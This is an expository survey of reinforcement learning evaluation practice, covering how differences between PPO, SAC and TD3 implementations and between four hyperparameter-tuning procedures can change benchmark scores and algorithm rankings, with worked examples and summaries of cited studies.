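Some implementation choices are in the code that connects the agent to the game. In Atari games with several lives, a program can end the training episode when the player loses a life or wait until the game is over. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that this choice can greatly change DQN's score. By default, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end the episode when a life is lost, while Gymnasium, the standard environment library, and Dopamine, a research library from Google, wait until the game is over.

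### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Researchers often treat different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that did so. Some used an implementation other than the original, and some switched between implementations within the same study.

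To test the assumption, they compared the PPO programs in Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and two other popular libraries, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same hyperparameters, closely following the original paper, and trained each five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The study used about 10,000 hours of GPU time.

A run counted as superhuman if its average score over the last 100 training episodes was above the human reference. The PPO implementations in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines reached this level in 50% of their runs, while those in RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Beating PPO with a new algorithm would therefore have been much easier if the PPO implementation came from RLlib or Tianshou.

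Hundal and colleagues combined the results from all the games using a measure of how often one program beats another, and found the three stronger programs about equal. In nine individual games, however, their scores differed significantly. The table gives the average scores for five of these.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with a cap of 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
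| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |

The researchers read the code of the three programs and found three possible causes, one of which was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped every episode after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, but Baselines allowed longer ones. When the researchers gave Baselines the same cap and trained it again, the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. The cap affects training because it limits how long an agent plays one game before starting another. In Atlantis it probably also affected the measured scores, since a longer episode gives an agent more time to collect points.

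The other two possible causes involved gradients, the calculated directions in which to change the network's weights. The programs limited the size of gradients with different library functions, and Baselines also averaged gradients across several processes. Hundal and colleagues turned off the limit in all three programs and repeated the comparison, then did the same with the averaging in Baselines. The differences between the programs remained both times, so neither feature had caused them.

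The only cause the researchers confirmed was the cap, which came from the environment libraries rather than the PPO code. Baselines used Gym, while the other two implementations used its successor, Gymnasium. Differences remained in six games. In response to the study, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that might explain these differences, one in the handling of time limits and the other in the clipping of value estimates.

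The count of nine games may be somewhat high. The researchers tested each of the 56 games separately at the 5% level, so even identical programs would differ "significantly" in about three games on average (56 × 0.05 = 2.8). Correcting for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0009 (0.05 / 56), and only Atlantis, Double Dunk, Chopper Command and Krull meet it. Once Baselines has the cap, only Chopper Command does. The programs may still differ in other games, because five runs each could easily miss a moderate difference. But the evidence for a difference among the three good programs that persists with the cap is much stronger in Chopper Command than elsewhere.

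The larger gap, between 50% and 15%, also needs careful interpretation. Hundal and colleagues followed each library's example code closely. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading example, so a better one might have given a much higher score with the same PPO code. RLlib's low scores remain unexplained because its developers had not responded to the report about PPO. The results still fairly measure what a careful user would have got by following the instructions.

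### Repeating a study with another program

A weak implementation doesn't necessarily change a study's conclusion, since it might lower all the scores equally. Hundal and colleagues tested this by repeating part of a 2017 study that recommended hyperparameters for DDPG. They used the same task, HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, but with the DDPG implementation from Stable Baselines3.

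The original study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller ones. In the repeat, a network with two layers of 100 units did about as well as the largest. The original study also found it best to leave rewards unscaled, but the repeat found no clear difference between the three scales. The repeat confirmed only the third conclusion, that a batch size of 128 was better than 64 or 32.

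Two of the three conclusions changed, both from a clear winner to no clear winner. That is a weaker result than a reversal, especially with five runs per setting. The researchers also compared their results with the published ones instead of rerunning the 2017 code, so other software differences may have contributed. The study ranked settings of only one algorithm, so it can't show whether changing the program would change a ranking of several algorithms.

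*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight simulated physics and robot tasks. Each implementation ran with four sets of hyperparameters: the three libraries' defaults and the values from the algorithm's original paper. With five seeds, this came to 3 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 runs of 3 million steps each.

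Janssens also read the code and found many differences, some of which would be easy to miss in a configuration file. TorchRL's setting for target network updates must be 0.995 to match a value of 0.005 in the other two libraries, so copying the number unchanged between TorchRL and either of them would almost entirely replace the target network at every update. When eight environments run at once, CleanRL's SAC counts eight steps of experience as one, so it trains on eight times as much data as its step count suggests.

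Even the option to clip value estimates works differently across libraries. CleanRL and TorchRL compute the error with and without clipping and use the larger, as the original PPO code does, while Stable Baselines3 always uses the clipped error. Suppose an estimate has moved from 10 to 9 when the target is 12, and the clip range is 0.2. CleanRL and TorchRL still push the estimate back up. Stable Baselines3 doesn't, because the clipped estimate is 9.8 whether the new estimate is 9 or 9.1.

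The programs often scored differently with the same hyperparameters. On Inverted Double Pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles on a cart, PPO with its original settings averaged 9,358 in CleanRL, 4,045 in TorchRL and 1,643 in Stable Baselines3. With CleanRL's default settings, the averages were 9,349, 8,694 and 9,354 respectively. A study that used only one of these configurations would have found either a large difference between CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 or almost none. Hundal and colleagues used only one configuration for PPO, so the gaps they found might have been larger or smaller with another.

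Janssens suspects that the handling of time limits contributed to CleanRL's lead on this task. When time runs out, CleanRL's PPO treats the episode as if the poles had fallen, with no further reward. The other two programs add an estimate of what the agent could still have earned, which is the theoretically correct method. The survey of reinforcement learning for economics cites earlier work in which confusing timeouts with true endings reduced performance by 20–40% on standard robot tasks. CleanRL's PPO makes this error but scored highest here. Janssens didn't test the code differences one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

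The ranking of the three algorithms was more stable than their scores. Janssens found that it stayed mostly the same across libraries when they used the same settings. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the comparisons. The results for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, show both patterns (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

| Settings | Library | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
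|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | Stable Baselines3 | 121 ± 4 | 127 ± 7 | 115 ± 27 |
| Original papers | CleanRL | 87 ± 17 | 111 ± 27 | 74 ± 25 |
| Original papers | TorchRL | 54 ± 23 | 128 ± 8 | 43 ± 38 |
| Library's own defaults | Stable Baselines3 | 99 ± 24 | 50 ± 40 | 114 ± 20 |
| Library's own defaults | CleanRL | 50 ± 2 | 136 ± 2 | 71 ± 25 |
| Library's own defaults | TorchRL | 61 ± 15 | 129 ± 12 | 93 ± 31 |

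With the original settings, TD3 had the highest average score in every library, followed by PPO and then SAC. TD3's lead over PPO ranged from 6 points in Stable Baselines3 to 75 in TorchRL. With the default settings, SAC clearly beat TD3 in Stable Baselines3 but clearly lost to it in CleanRL.

The reversal came largely from the settings. When Janssens ran the TD3 program from Stable Baselines3 with CleanRL's defaults, its average rose from 50 to 125. One difference is that Stable Baselines3 starts training TD3 after 100 steps of experience and CleanRL after 25,000.

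The thesis therefore agrees with Hundal and colleagues that implementations aren't interchangeable, but it gives some reason to trust rankings made with shared settings. The settings were not fully shared, though, because Janssens left a hyperparameter at each library's own value if any of the libraries offered no way to change it. For example, TD3 had a larger network in Stable Baselines3 than in the other two libraries, and BenchMARL would have counted network size as a setting rather than as part of the implementation.

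### One codebase for every algorithm

The main response to these findings is a proposal to write all the algorithms in one codebase, so that only the learning rule differs. A shared codebase would have prevented the frame cap problem, because all the agents would have played the same version of the games. SLM Lab's modular design follows this idea, and *ObjectRL* (2025) presents a newer library meant to make algorithms easier to modify and compare.

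Andrychowicz and colleagues used their program in this way to compare six rules for updating the policy, including PPO's. PPO's rule did best on four of the five robot tasks and was among the best on the fifth. All six shared the same code for starting weights, rescaling and everything else, so hidden differences in that code can't explain the result.

Identical settings can still favour one rule. In this experiment, the researchers varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and each rule's own hyperparameters. They kept the other settings close to the defaults for PPO, even when they tested the other five rules. Some of those five were also designed for other conditions, and Andrychowicz and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show which rule is better in general.

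They have a partial answer to the objection. PPO's rule still won on the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid, when each rule had its best hyperparameter value. The original PPO paper hadn't used those tasks, so nobody had tuned its settings for them. But the settings may suit PPO's rule on robot tasks in general. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, also finds that standardized code isn't enough for a fair comparison, because tuning each algorithm can change how they rank.

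Researchers who share code also share its bugs. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether serious bugs can be noticed because agents fail to learn. They deliberately corrupted the data that passes between the environment and the training program while PPO trained on four simulated control tasks. The corruptions included replacing observations with old ones, setting rewards to zero and skipping steps.

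When a fault changed only some of the values it could reach, checking the learning curve for sufficient improvement caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing them with ten healthy runs caught at most 21%. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that performed within or above the normal range for healthy ones. This suggests that small faults usually do little harm, at least for PPO on these fairly easy tasks.

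The recorded scores were less reliable. In Pendulum, where all rewards are negative or zero, a return of 0 is perfect. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the training log showed a perfect score, but the agents' real returns were between −1,196 and −1,639. They also found a milder fault of this kind in Gymnasium 1.3, which in one mode left the first reward of nearly every episode out of the recorded return.

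Such a fault can distort a ranking even if it affects every algorithm, because algorithms use the same data differently. In 12 runs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, Gou and Lu corrupted only the observation on which an episode ended when the robot fell. The PPO program never used that observation, so the final weights were identical to those from runs without the corruption. An algorithm that did use it would have learned from false data.

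Gou and Lu recommend recording every step on both sides of the connection and comparing the records. This caught all the corrupted data in the 585 faulty runs where they tried it, and typically added about 3% to the training time on Pendulum. It can't find a mistake inside the environment or in the learning rule, because the two records would still match. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes defects in the reward function and the model of the environment that could silently bias a comparison of five agents.

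A second codebase can help catch those mistakes. If PPO beats SAC in two programs written by different people, a bug in one of them is a less likely explanation. If the order changes, the researchers know to start by comparing the two programs. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) uses a second implementation as a check, but cites earlier experiments in which separately written programs tended to contain the same mistakes. PPO programs aren't fully separate either. According to Janssens, most of the practical tricks in the three libraries' versions come from a single blog post, so an error in that post could appear in all of them.

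## Four meanings of consistent settings

Changing a hyperparameter can reverse the ranking of two algorithms, even when both are implemented correctly. Researchers therefore ask for consistent settings, but they use the phrase for at least four procedures. They may give every algorithm the same values, tune each algorithm separately for each task, choose one setting per algorithm for all the tasks, or draw the settings at random. Each procedure is defensible, but the choice between them can change which algorithm appears better.

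### One pair of algorithms under four procedures

Let g(E, θ) stand for an algorithm's mean score on task E with hyperparameters θ, where θ may be a single learning rate or a long list of values. With N tasks, the procedures give the algorithm these overall scores:

| Procedure | Overall score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | (1/N) Σ_E g(E, θ), with the same θ for every algorithm | Which algorithm does better at this particular setting? |
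| Per-task tuning | (1/N) Σ_E max_θ g(E, θ) | How well can the algorithm do if someone tunes it for each task? |
| One setting per algorithm | max_θ (1/N) Σ_E g(E, θ) | How well can it do if one setting has to serve for all the tasks? |
| Random settings | (1/N) Σ_E mean_θ g(E, θ), with θ drawn from a chosen distribution | How well will it do for someone who doesn't know how to set it? |

Suppose algorithms A and B have only one hyperparameter, the learning rate, and there are two values to choose from. Their mean scores on two tasks, already on a common scale, are:

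| | Task 1, rate 0.0003 | Task 1, rate 0.001 | Task 2, rate 0.0003 | Task 2, rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 95 | 85 | 30 |

These eight numbers are enough to make either algorithm the winner:

| Procedure | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rate of 0.0003 | 85 | 77.5 | A |
| Shared rate of 0.001 | 55 | 62.5 | B |
| Per-task tuning | 85 | 90 | B |
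| One setting per algorithm | 85 | 77.5 | A |
| Random settings, both rates equally likely | 70 | 70 | Tie |

B has the highest score on both tasks, but it needs a different learning rate for each. With per-task tuning, it averages (95 + 85) / 2 = 90. With one rate for both tasks, its best average is 77.5. A does best at 0.0003 on both tasks, so using a single rate doesn't lower its average.

None of the five results is a mistake. Someone who has a simulator for task 1 and time to try both rates should use B, while someone who has to choose one rate for both tasks should use A.

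For any one algorithm and list of candidate values, per-task tuning gives a score at least as high as the other procedures, because choosing separately for each task can't do worse than choosing once. One setting per algorithm comes next, since the best setting can't do worse than a shared value or an average over all the values. B's score ranges from 62.5 to 90 depending on the procedure, with the same code and tasks. So if a table copies one algorithm's score from a paper with per-task tuning and another's from a paper with a single setting, the first algorithm gets an advantage unrelated to its learning rule.

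### The same values for every algorithm

Shared values are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare two files. They also make sense when the algorithms differ in one small part, as DQN and Double DQN do, or when researchers compare several programs for the same algorithm, as in the study of five PPO implementations.

The case is weaker for algorithms that use the same setting in different ways, as MAPPO and QMIX do with the learning rate they share in BenchMARL. BenchMARL aims for shared settings that are "agnostic of the algorithm, task or model used", but a learning rate is agnostic only in the sense that every algorithm has one. MAPPO uses it to adjust a policy and a critic, while QMIX uses it to adjust value estimates, and the two can also make different numbers of updates per cycle. A rate that suits MAPPO may be far too high or too low for QMIX.

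A shared rate can help one algorithm even if nobody chose it for that purpose. In the example above, choosing between 0.0003 and 0.001 by coin toss would be impartial, but the toss would still decide which algorithm won.

It is better to repeat the whole benchmark at several rates. With five rates, the twelve-run comparison in BenchMARL would take 60 runs and give a table like the one for A and B, from which a reader could calculate all four overall scores. If MAPPO beats QMIX at every rate on every task, it ranks first under all four procedures (provided that random settings are drawn from the same distribution for both), and its win doesn't depend on which of those rates is chosen. If the order changes with the rate, this wouldn't be visible from a single launch.

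### Tuning each algorithm for each task

Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually want to know whether it can beat others on certain tasks, and per-task tuning suits that question. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls the result idealized performance. It can help in judging a new idea, because an algorithm that does badly on a task even after extensive tuning probably has a real problem there. But Patterson and colleagues, who wrote the paper, generally advise against reporting scores for the best hyperparameters on each task, because researchers can easily mislead themselves.

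Part of the difficulty is giving each algorithm equal effort. As a minimum, Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each. If an algorithm with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, an algorithm with two should be tested at six combinations, such as three values of one and two of the other. Even then, six values cover one hyperparameter much better than six combinations cover two.

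The same trade-off appears in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that get guidance from an existing expert. Every method gets 30 tuning trials, and each trial trains 20 seeds for up to a million steps. The new method, EDGE, has two more hyperparameters than the others, so its 30 trials have to cover a larger space. If anything, this should put EDGE at a disadvantage, which makes a win for it more convincing. The final scores come from 100 runs with new seeds on three of the tasks and 50 on the fourth.

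Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials can rule out the simplest complaint, that the researchers neglected the baselines. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains agents to break into simulated computer networks, uses 250 tuning trials for each algorithm. It concludes that the differences in performance reflect how well each algorithm fits the task, not how well the researchers tuned it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the search ranges may still have suited one algorithm better than another.

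Researchers also know their own algorithm better than its rivals, and no number of trials can correct for that. Patterson and colleagues suggest comparing on tasks where the rival's developers already got good results, since they presumably tuned it carefully. Another option is to handicap one's own algorithm, for example with a smaller network. If it still wins, its true advantage is probably larger than the measured one.

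#### Scores that don't survive new seeds

Choosing the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate performance. If 100 settings are equally good, the one with the luckiest seeds will look best. Trying 1,000 equally good settings would raise the reported score further without improving the algorithm. The usual remedy is to choose a setting using one set of runs, then measure it again with new seeds.

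In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) showed how much the new seeds can matter. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing itself upward, and SAC on Pendulum. They used three automatic tuning methods: random search, DEHB (an evolutionary search that drops weak settings after short runs) and PB2 (which trains several agents at once and can change their settings along the way). They gave each method a budget of ten full training runs, repeated the tuning five times and tested each chosen setting on ten new seeds. The table shows the results for tuning with a single seed. Scores are negated returns, so lower is better.

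| Algorithm and task | Tuning method | Score on the tuning seed | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Acrobot | DEHB | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| PPO on Acrobot | Random search | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| PPO on Acrobot | PB2 | 305.3 | 353.7 |
| SAC on Pendulum | PB2 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| SAC on Pendulum | Random search | 88.6 | 168.3 |
| SAC on Pendulum | DEHB | 111.5 | 150.5 |

On Pendulum, the order of the three tuning methods reversed. On Acrobot, DEHB looked slightly better than random search at first, but its average was more than twice as bad on the new seeds. Some of these averages are very uncertain (the average of 341.3 has a standard deviation of 183.1), so the exact order may not be reliable, but all six scores got worse.

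Both numbers in the first row are for PPO after the same tuning. If a paper reported 70.6 for its own method and 341.3 for a baseline, it would appear to show an almost fivefold improvement even though the two algorithms were identical. Eimer and colleagues warn that papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning, so readers usually can't tell whether this has happened.

Tuning on more seeds sometimes helped. With three seeds instead of one, PB2's test score on Pendulum improved from 840.7 to 171.0, and random search's score on Acrobot improved from 136.8 to 98.8. But DEHB's score on Acrobot worsened from 341.3 with one seed to 381.1 with three and 465.1 with five. Eimer and colleagues think that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. Testing on new seeds is a more dependable safeguard because it reveals bad settings even when the search has chosen them.

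Eimer and colleagues recommend choosing the tuning seeds, test seeds, range of settings and budget in advance. The test seeds, range and budget should be the same for the new algorithm and its baselines. They prefer tuning again to reusing published settings when the researcher doesn't know how those settings were chosen.

Even with new seeds, the chosen setting may not be the best one. Patterson and colleagues point out that if the first stage missed a better setting, 100 new runs can still give a narrow confidence interval, but that interval describes the chosen setting rather than the best the algorithm could do. They propose resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the best setting again each time, which shows how much the result depends on the choice.

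#### Keeping the best of three variants

SLM Lab tells users to test three variants of PPO on each Atari game and use the best result. The variants differ in λ, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much PPO relies on the rewards it received, rather than its value network's predictions, when it estimates how good an action was. SLM Lab suggests 0.95 for strategic games such as Qbert, 0.85 for mixed games such as Ms. Pac-Man and 0.70 for action games such as Breakout and Pong.

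This is per-task tuning on a small scale, and it's sensible advice for someone who wants a good Breakout agent. It becomes a problem when PPO's results are listed beside those of A2C or SAC, because SLM Lab has only one Atari template for each of those, which gives them one attempt per game to PPO's three.

In the numerical example, this is like giving B a different learning rate for each task while holding A to 0.001. B would win 90 to 55, and much of the gap would come from the unequal treatment. If A used 0.0003 instead, B would still win 90 to 85. When each algorithm has to use one rate for all tasks, A wins 85 to 77.5.

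Luck adds to the advantage. If the three variants were equally good on a game and their average scores were normally distributed, the best of the three would typically score about 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 100 points, that's a bonus of about 85 points for PPO. The same SLM Lab page forbids raw search results in benchmark tables and requires a final validation run. If users apply that rule to the choice of λ and report only the new run, they remove this bonus, but PPO would still benefit from a suitable λ for each game.

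To make the comparison equal, SLM Lab could use one value of λ for all the games, or its users could try three variants of A2C and SAC as well. It would take less work to check only PPO's default variant. If that variant beats A2C on a game, the three attempts can't be the reason for PPO's advantage there.

A paper can also mix procedures without this problem. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests a new policy improvement rule in several existing algorithms, following the tuning custom for each. It tunes ReBRAC, which learns from a fixed dataset, separately for each environment, but uses one setting for a whole domain with SAC. It compares each algorithm with a modified version of itself, tuned in the same way. The mixed procedures are a problem only if a reader compares the ReBRAC results with the SAC results.

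### One setting for all tasks

Someone who wants an algorithm for a new problem may have no chance to tune it there. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a benchmark that rewards algorithms for working well without retuning. The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark has four steps:

1. Run every setting of an algorithm on every task a few times, for example three.
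2. Convert the scores on each task to a common scale.
3. Average each setting's converted scores across the tasks and choose the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that one setting many more times on every task, for example 100, and report the results.

The last step takes less computation than it seems to, because each algorithm has only one setting left. The first step can be short because the researchers only need to know which setting does best on average, and averaging over tasks reduces some of the noise.

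For the second step, the benchmark puts all the results on a task into one pool, including every algorithm, setting and run. The normalized score is the share of the pool that a result beats:

normalized score of x = (number of results in the pool below x) / (number of results in the pool)

A score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the results were worse. The score needs no human or random reference, and a task with huge scores can't dominate the average. However, the gap between two results affects their scores only through the number of results that fall between them.

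This can change a ranking too. If each mean score for A and B counts as one result, the pool is 60, 70, 90 and 95 for task 1, and 30, 50, 80 and 85 for task 2. At a rate of 0.0003, A beats two of the four results on each task, so it averages 0.5. B beats one on task 1 and three on task 2, so it also averages 0.5. A's win by 85 to 77.5 becomes a tie because its 20-point lead on task 1 and B's 5-point lead on task 2 each count as one place. A real pool has far more results, so a large gap will usually contain more of them than a small one. But the scores still depend on which other algorithms and settings the researchers include.

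#### A failure that per-task tuning hid

Patterson and colleagues tried the benchmark on six small control tasks with four algorithms. DQN and DeepQ used neural networks and had 48 settings each. DeepQ is a version of DQN that trains on the plain squared error, without limiting the effect of large errors. QLearning and ESARSA used simpler linear estimates and had 72 settings each.

DeepQ looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each task. But no single setting worked well on all six tasks, and the one with the best average did worse than random play on Lunar Lander and on Cliff World, a grid with a dangerous edge. The ranking of the four algorithms was the same under both kinds of tuning, so the ranking alone would not have shown this failure.

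The final ranking was ESARSA, QLearning, DeepQ and DQN, with both linear algorithms ahead of both neural networks. Not much can be inferred about Atari from this ranking, because linear estimates of this kind would work poorly on images. But it suggests that the neural networks had difficulty on these simple tasks partly because it was hard to find one setting that worked on all of them.

Castro objects to aggregate results in general because algorithms' sensitivity to hyperparameters and the resulting rankings vary widely between environments. DeepQ is a good example of what an average can hide. The benchmark partly addresses this objection because its last step produces a score for each task as well as an overall score.

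#### How often small studies get the order wrong

To test how reliable per-task tuning is, Patterson and colleagues ran every combination of algorithm, setting and task 250 times and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples from these results to simulate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned the four algorithms separately on each task. The table shows how often these simulated papers ranked the algorithms in the wrong order, for each number of runs per setting.

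| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Three runs were nearly enough to rank the algorithms correctly on Cartpole, but on Acrobot even 30 runs gave the wrong order more than a fifth of the time. An order counts as wrong even if only two neighbouring algorithms are swapped, so some of these errors may be minor. Still, many papers use fewer than 30 runs, and researchers have no way of knowing whether their task is more like Cartpole or Acrobot.

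The new benchmark gave the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated studies, each of which used three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final evaluation. This took about 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for per-task tuning with ten runs per setting.

The contrast is not quite direct, because the benchmark required only one order for the six tasks together, while the papers in the table required one for each task. Patterson and colleagues say that the benchmark's conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent. Its perfect record is good evidence that few runs are enough to order the algorithms across all six tasks, but a researcher who cares about Acrobot in particular still needs many.

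#### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

The benchmark's setting is chosen with knowledge of all the tasks, which someone with a new problem doesn't have. A stricter version is to tune on a few tasks and keep that setting for the rest. Atari researchers have done this by tuning on five games. Castro recommends stating which environments are for training and which are for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments.

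Patterson and colleagues simulated something close to this by tuning on two randomly chosen tasks and evaluating on all six. With three runs per setting, only about 40% of the simulated studies ranked the algorithms correctly. The 95% interval for DQN's score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on four tasks with 100 runs per setting separated DQN from DeepQ but still couldn't separate the two linear algorithms.

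For these four algorithms, a setting that works on some tasks may fail badly on another, so a good score with one setting on six known tasks is weaker evidence about performance on a seventh than it might appear.

#### A test of two kinds of noise

The one-setting rule is also useful for testing a single design choice. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions. Its developers used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random value is correlated with the one before. Later researchers replaced it with independent Gaussian noise and reported that the change made no difference, but according to Patterson and colleagues, nobody had tested this carefully.

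Patterson and colleagues compared the two on 28 simulated control tasks. They tried 36 settings with three runs per task, so each setting was judged on 84 runs, and then ran the chosen setting 30 times per task. The overall scores did not differ meaningfully. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did better on ten tasks, but the improvement was large only on Walker Run, and that may be a side effect of using one setting for all tasks. Someone who cares only about Walker Run would have to tune both versions on that task.

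Researchers outside reinforcement learning use the same rule. The "self-tuning" category of AlgoPerf, a competition between methods for training neural networks, requires one configuration to succeed on nine different training jobs. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that the learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters, and that the ranges of good learning rates were often hard to reconcile across the nine jobs. B has the same difficulty in the example.

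### Settings drawn at random

Even the one-setting rule involves a search for the best value. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argue that tuning first and reporting afterwards can't show which algorithms work well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each, because it ignores the experience used in tuning.

They give the extreme example of declaring every weight of the policy to be a hyperparameter. Tuning would then find an excellent policy, and the "algorithm" would perform perfectly from the first step without having learned anything. Ordinary tuning also builds in a little knowledge of the particular task, such as how much exploration it needs.

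Jordan and colleagues evaluate only what they call complete algorithms, which need no input except basic facts about the task, such as the number of actions. An algorithm with open hyperparameters becomes complete when someone specifies a distribution to draw them from. Each run then uses a new random setting, and bad settings count against the algorithm in proportion to how often they come up.

The experiment covered 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs for each combination, or 1.65 million in total. Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rate with a method called Parl2 had the highest overall scores, 0.46 and 0.44. The third scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05.

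The top two algorithms did better than the rest, largely because they rarely diverged, but PPO's last place is much less certain. The 95% intervals allow any rank from third to eleventh for PPO and for the other eight algorithms below the top two. On the tasks with continuous states, all the algorithms also used linear estimates, whereas most benchmarks run PPO with neural networks. According to Jordan and colleagues, all 11 algorithms could perform almost optimally when properly tuned, so per-task tuning would have hidden most of the difference between them.

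"Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" weights tasks using the equilibrium of a game in which one player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and an opponent picks the task and the algorithm to compare it against to keep the score low. An algorithm therefore can't improve its rank just because the suite contains many slight variations of a task it does well on.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on the assumed distribution of settings. A and B tie at 70 if both learning rates are equally likely. If 0.0003 is twice as likely as 0.001, A wins 75 to 72.5, and if 0.001 is twice as likely, B wins 67.5 to 65. Most users also don't choose their settings blindly, but start with published values and adjust the ones they think matter.

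Jordan and colleagues can reply that the distribution is part of the algorithm's definition. If developers know which learning rates work, they can narrow the distribution and get credit for that knowledge. If they narrow it to a single value, the procedure tests only that setting. The random draw is most useful for new or difficult algorithms that don't yet have reliable defaults, and it requires researchers to publish their distributions with their scores.

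### Measuring dependence on tuning

The gap between two of these procedures is informative in itself. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the amount it gains from separate tuning for each task:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_E max_θ g(E, θ) − max_θ (1/N) Σ_E g(E, θ)

An algorithm's sensitivity is its score with per-task tuning minus its score with one setting across all tasks. A's sensitivity is 85 − 85 = 0, and B's is 90 − 77.5 = 12.5. Scores from real tasks first need a common scale, so Adkins and colleagues set the 5th percentile of all results on a task to 0 and the 95th to 1.

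They applied the measure to PPO and six modified versions, most of which normalize some quantity during training. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which gave 5⁴ = 625 settings. They ran each algorithm 200 times per setting on each of five simulated robot tasks, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

Three of the modifications rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected. Researchers had hoped such rescaling would make algorithms easier to tune. All three raised the score with per-task tuning, but also raised the sensitivity. The score rose by more than the sensitivity for the most common version, which subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation, but by less for the other two, which are based on DreamerV3.

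Since the one-setting score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, it must have fallen for those last two. By the central estimates, they beat ordinary PPO when all are tuned per task, but lose to it when each uses one setting throughout. This is the same reversal as in the invented example of A and B, but with widely used techniques. Both would have looked like improvements in a paper that tuned for each task.

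An algorithm can have zero sensitivity by this definition and still be easy to set badly. A, for example, loses 30 points on both tasks at a rate of 0.001. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that researchers call an algorithm sensitive either when different environments require different settings or when small changes to a setting matter. B is sensitive in the first sense but A is not, even though A's score depends heavily on choosing the one good rate.

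*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) measures something closer to A's problem. It compares PPO, the related method GRPO and a new method that learns from comparisons between outcomes. For each method, it calculates the gain at the worst of nine settings as a share of the gain at the best. On Lunar Lander, PPO kept 54%, GRPO 86% and the new method 89%. The order reversed on Acrobot, where PPO kept 92%, GRPO 83% and the new method 74%. An earlier sweep with three seeds had suggested that the new method was the least sensitive overall, but a preplanned test with ten seeds didn't support this.

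Every such measure also depends on which tasks the researchers include. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN looked easy to tune on Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, a common trio in small studies. It looked harder to tune when they added Puddle World, because few learning rates worked well on both Cartpole and Puddle World. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding tasks on which every setting does well. But when they left out each of their five tasks in turn, the modified versions of PPO mostly kept their positions relative to the original.

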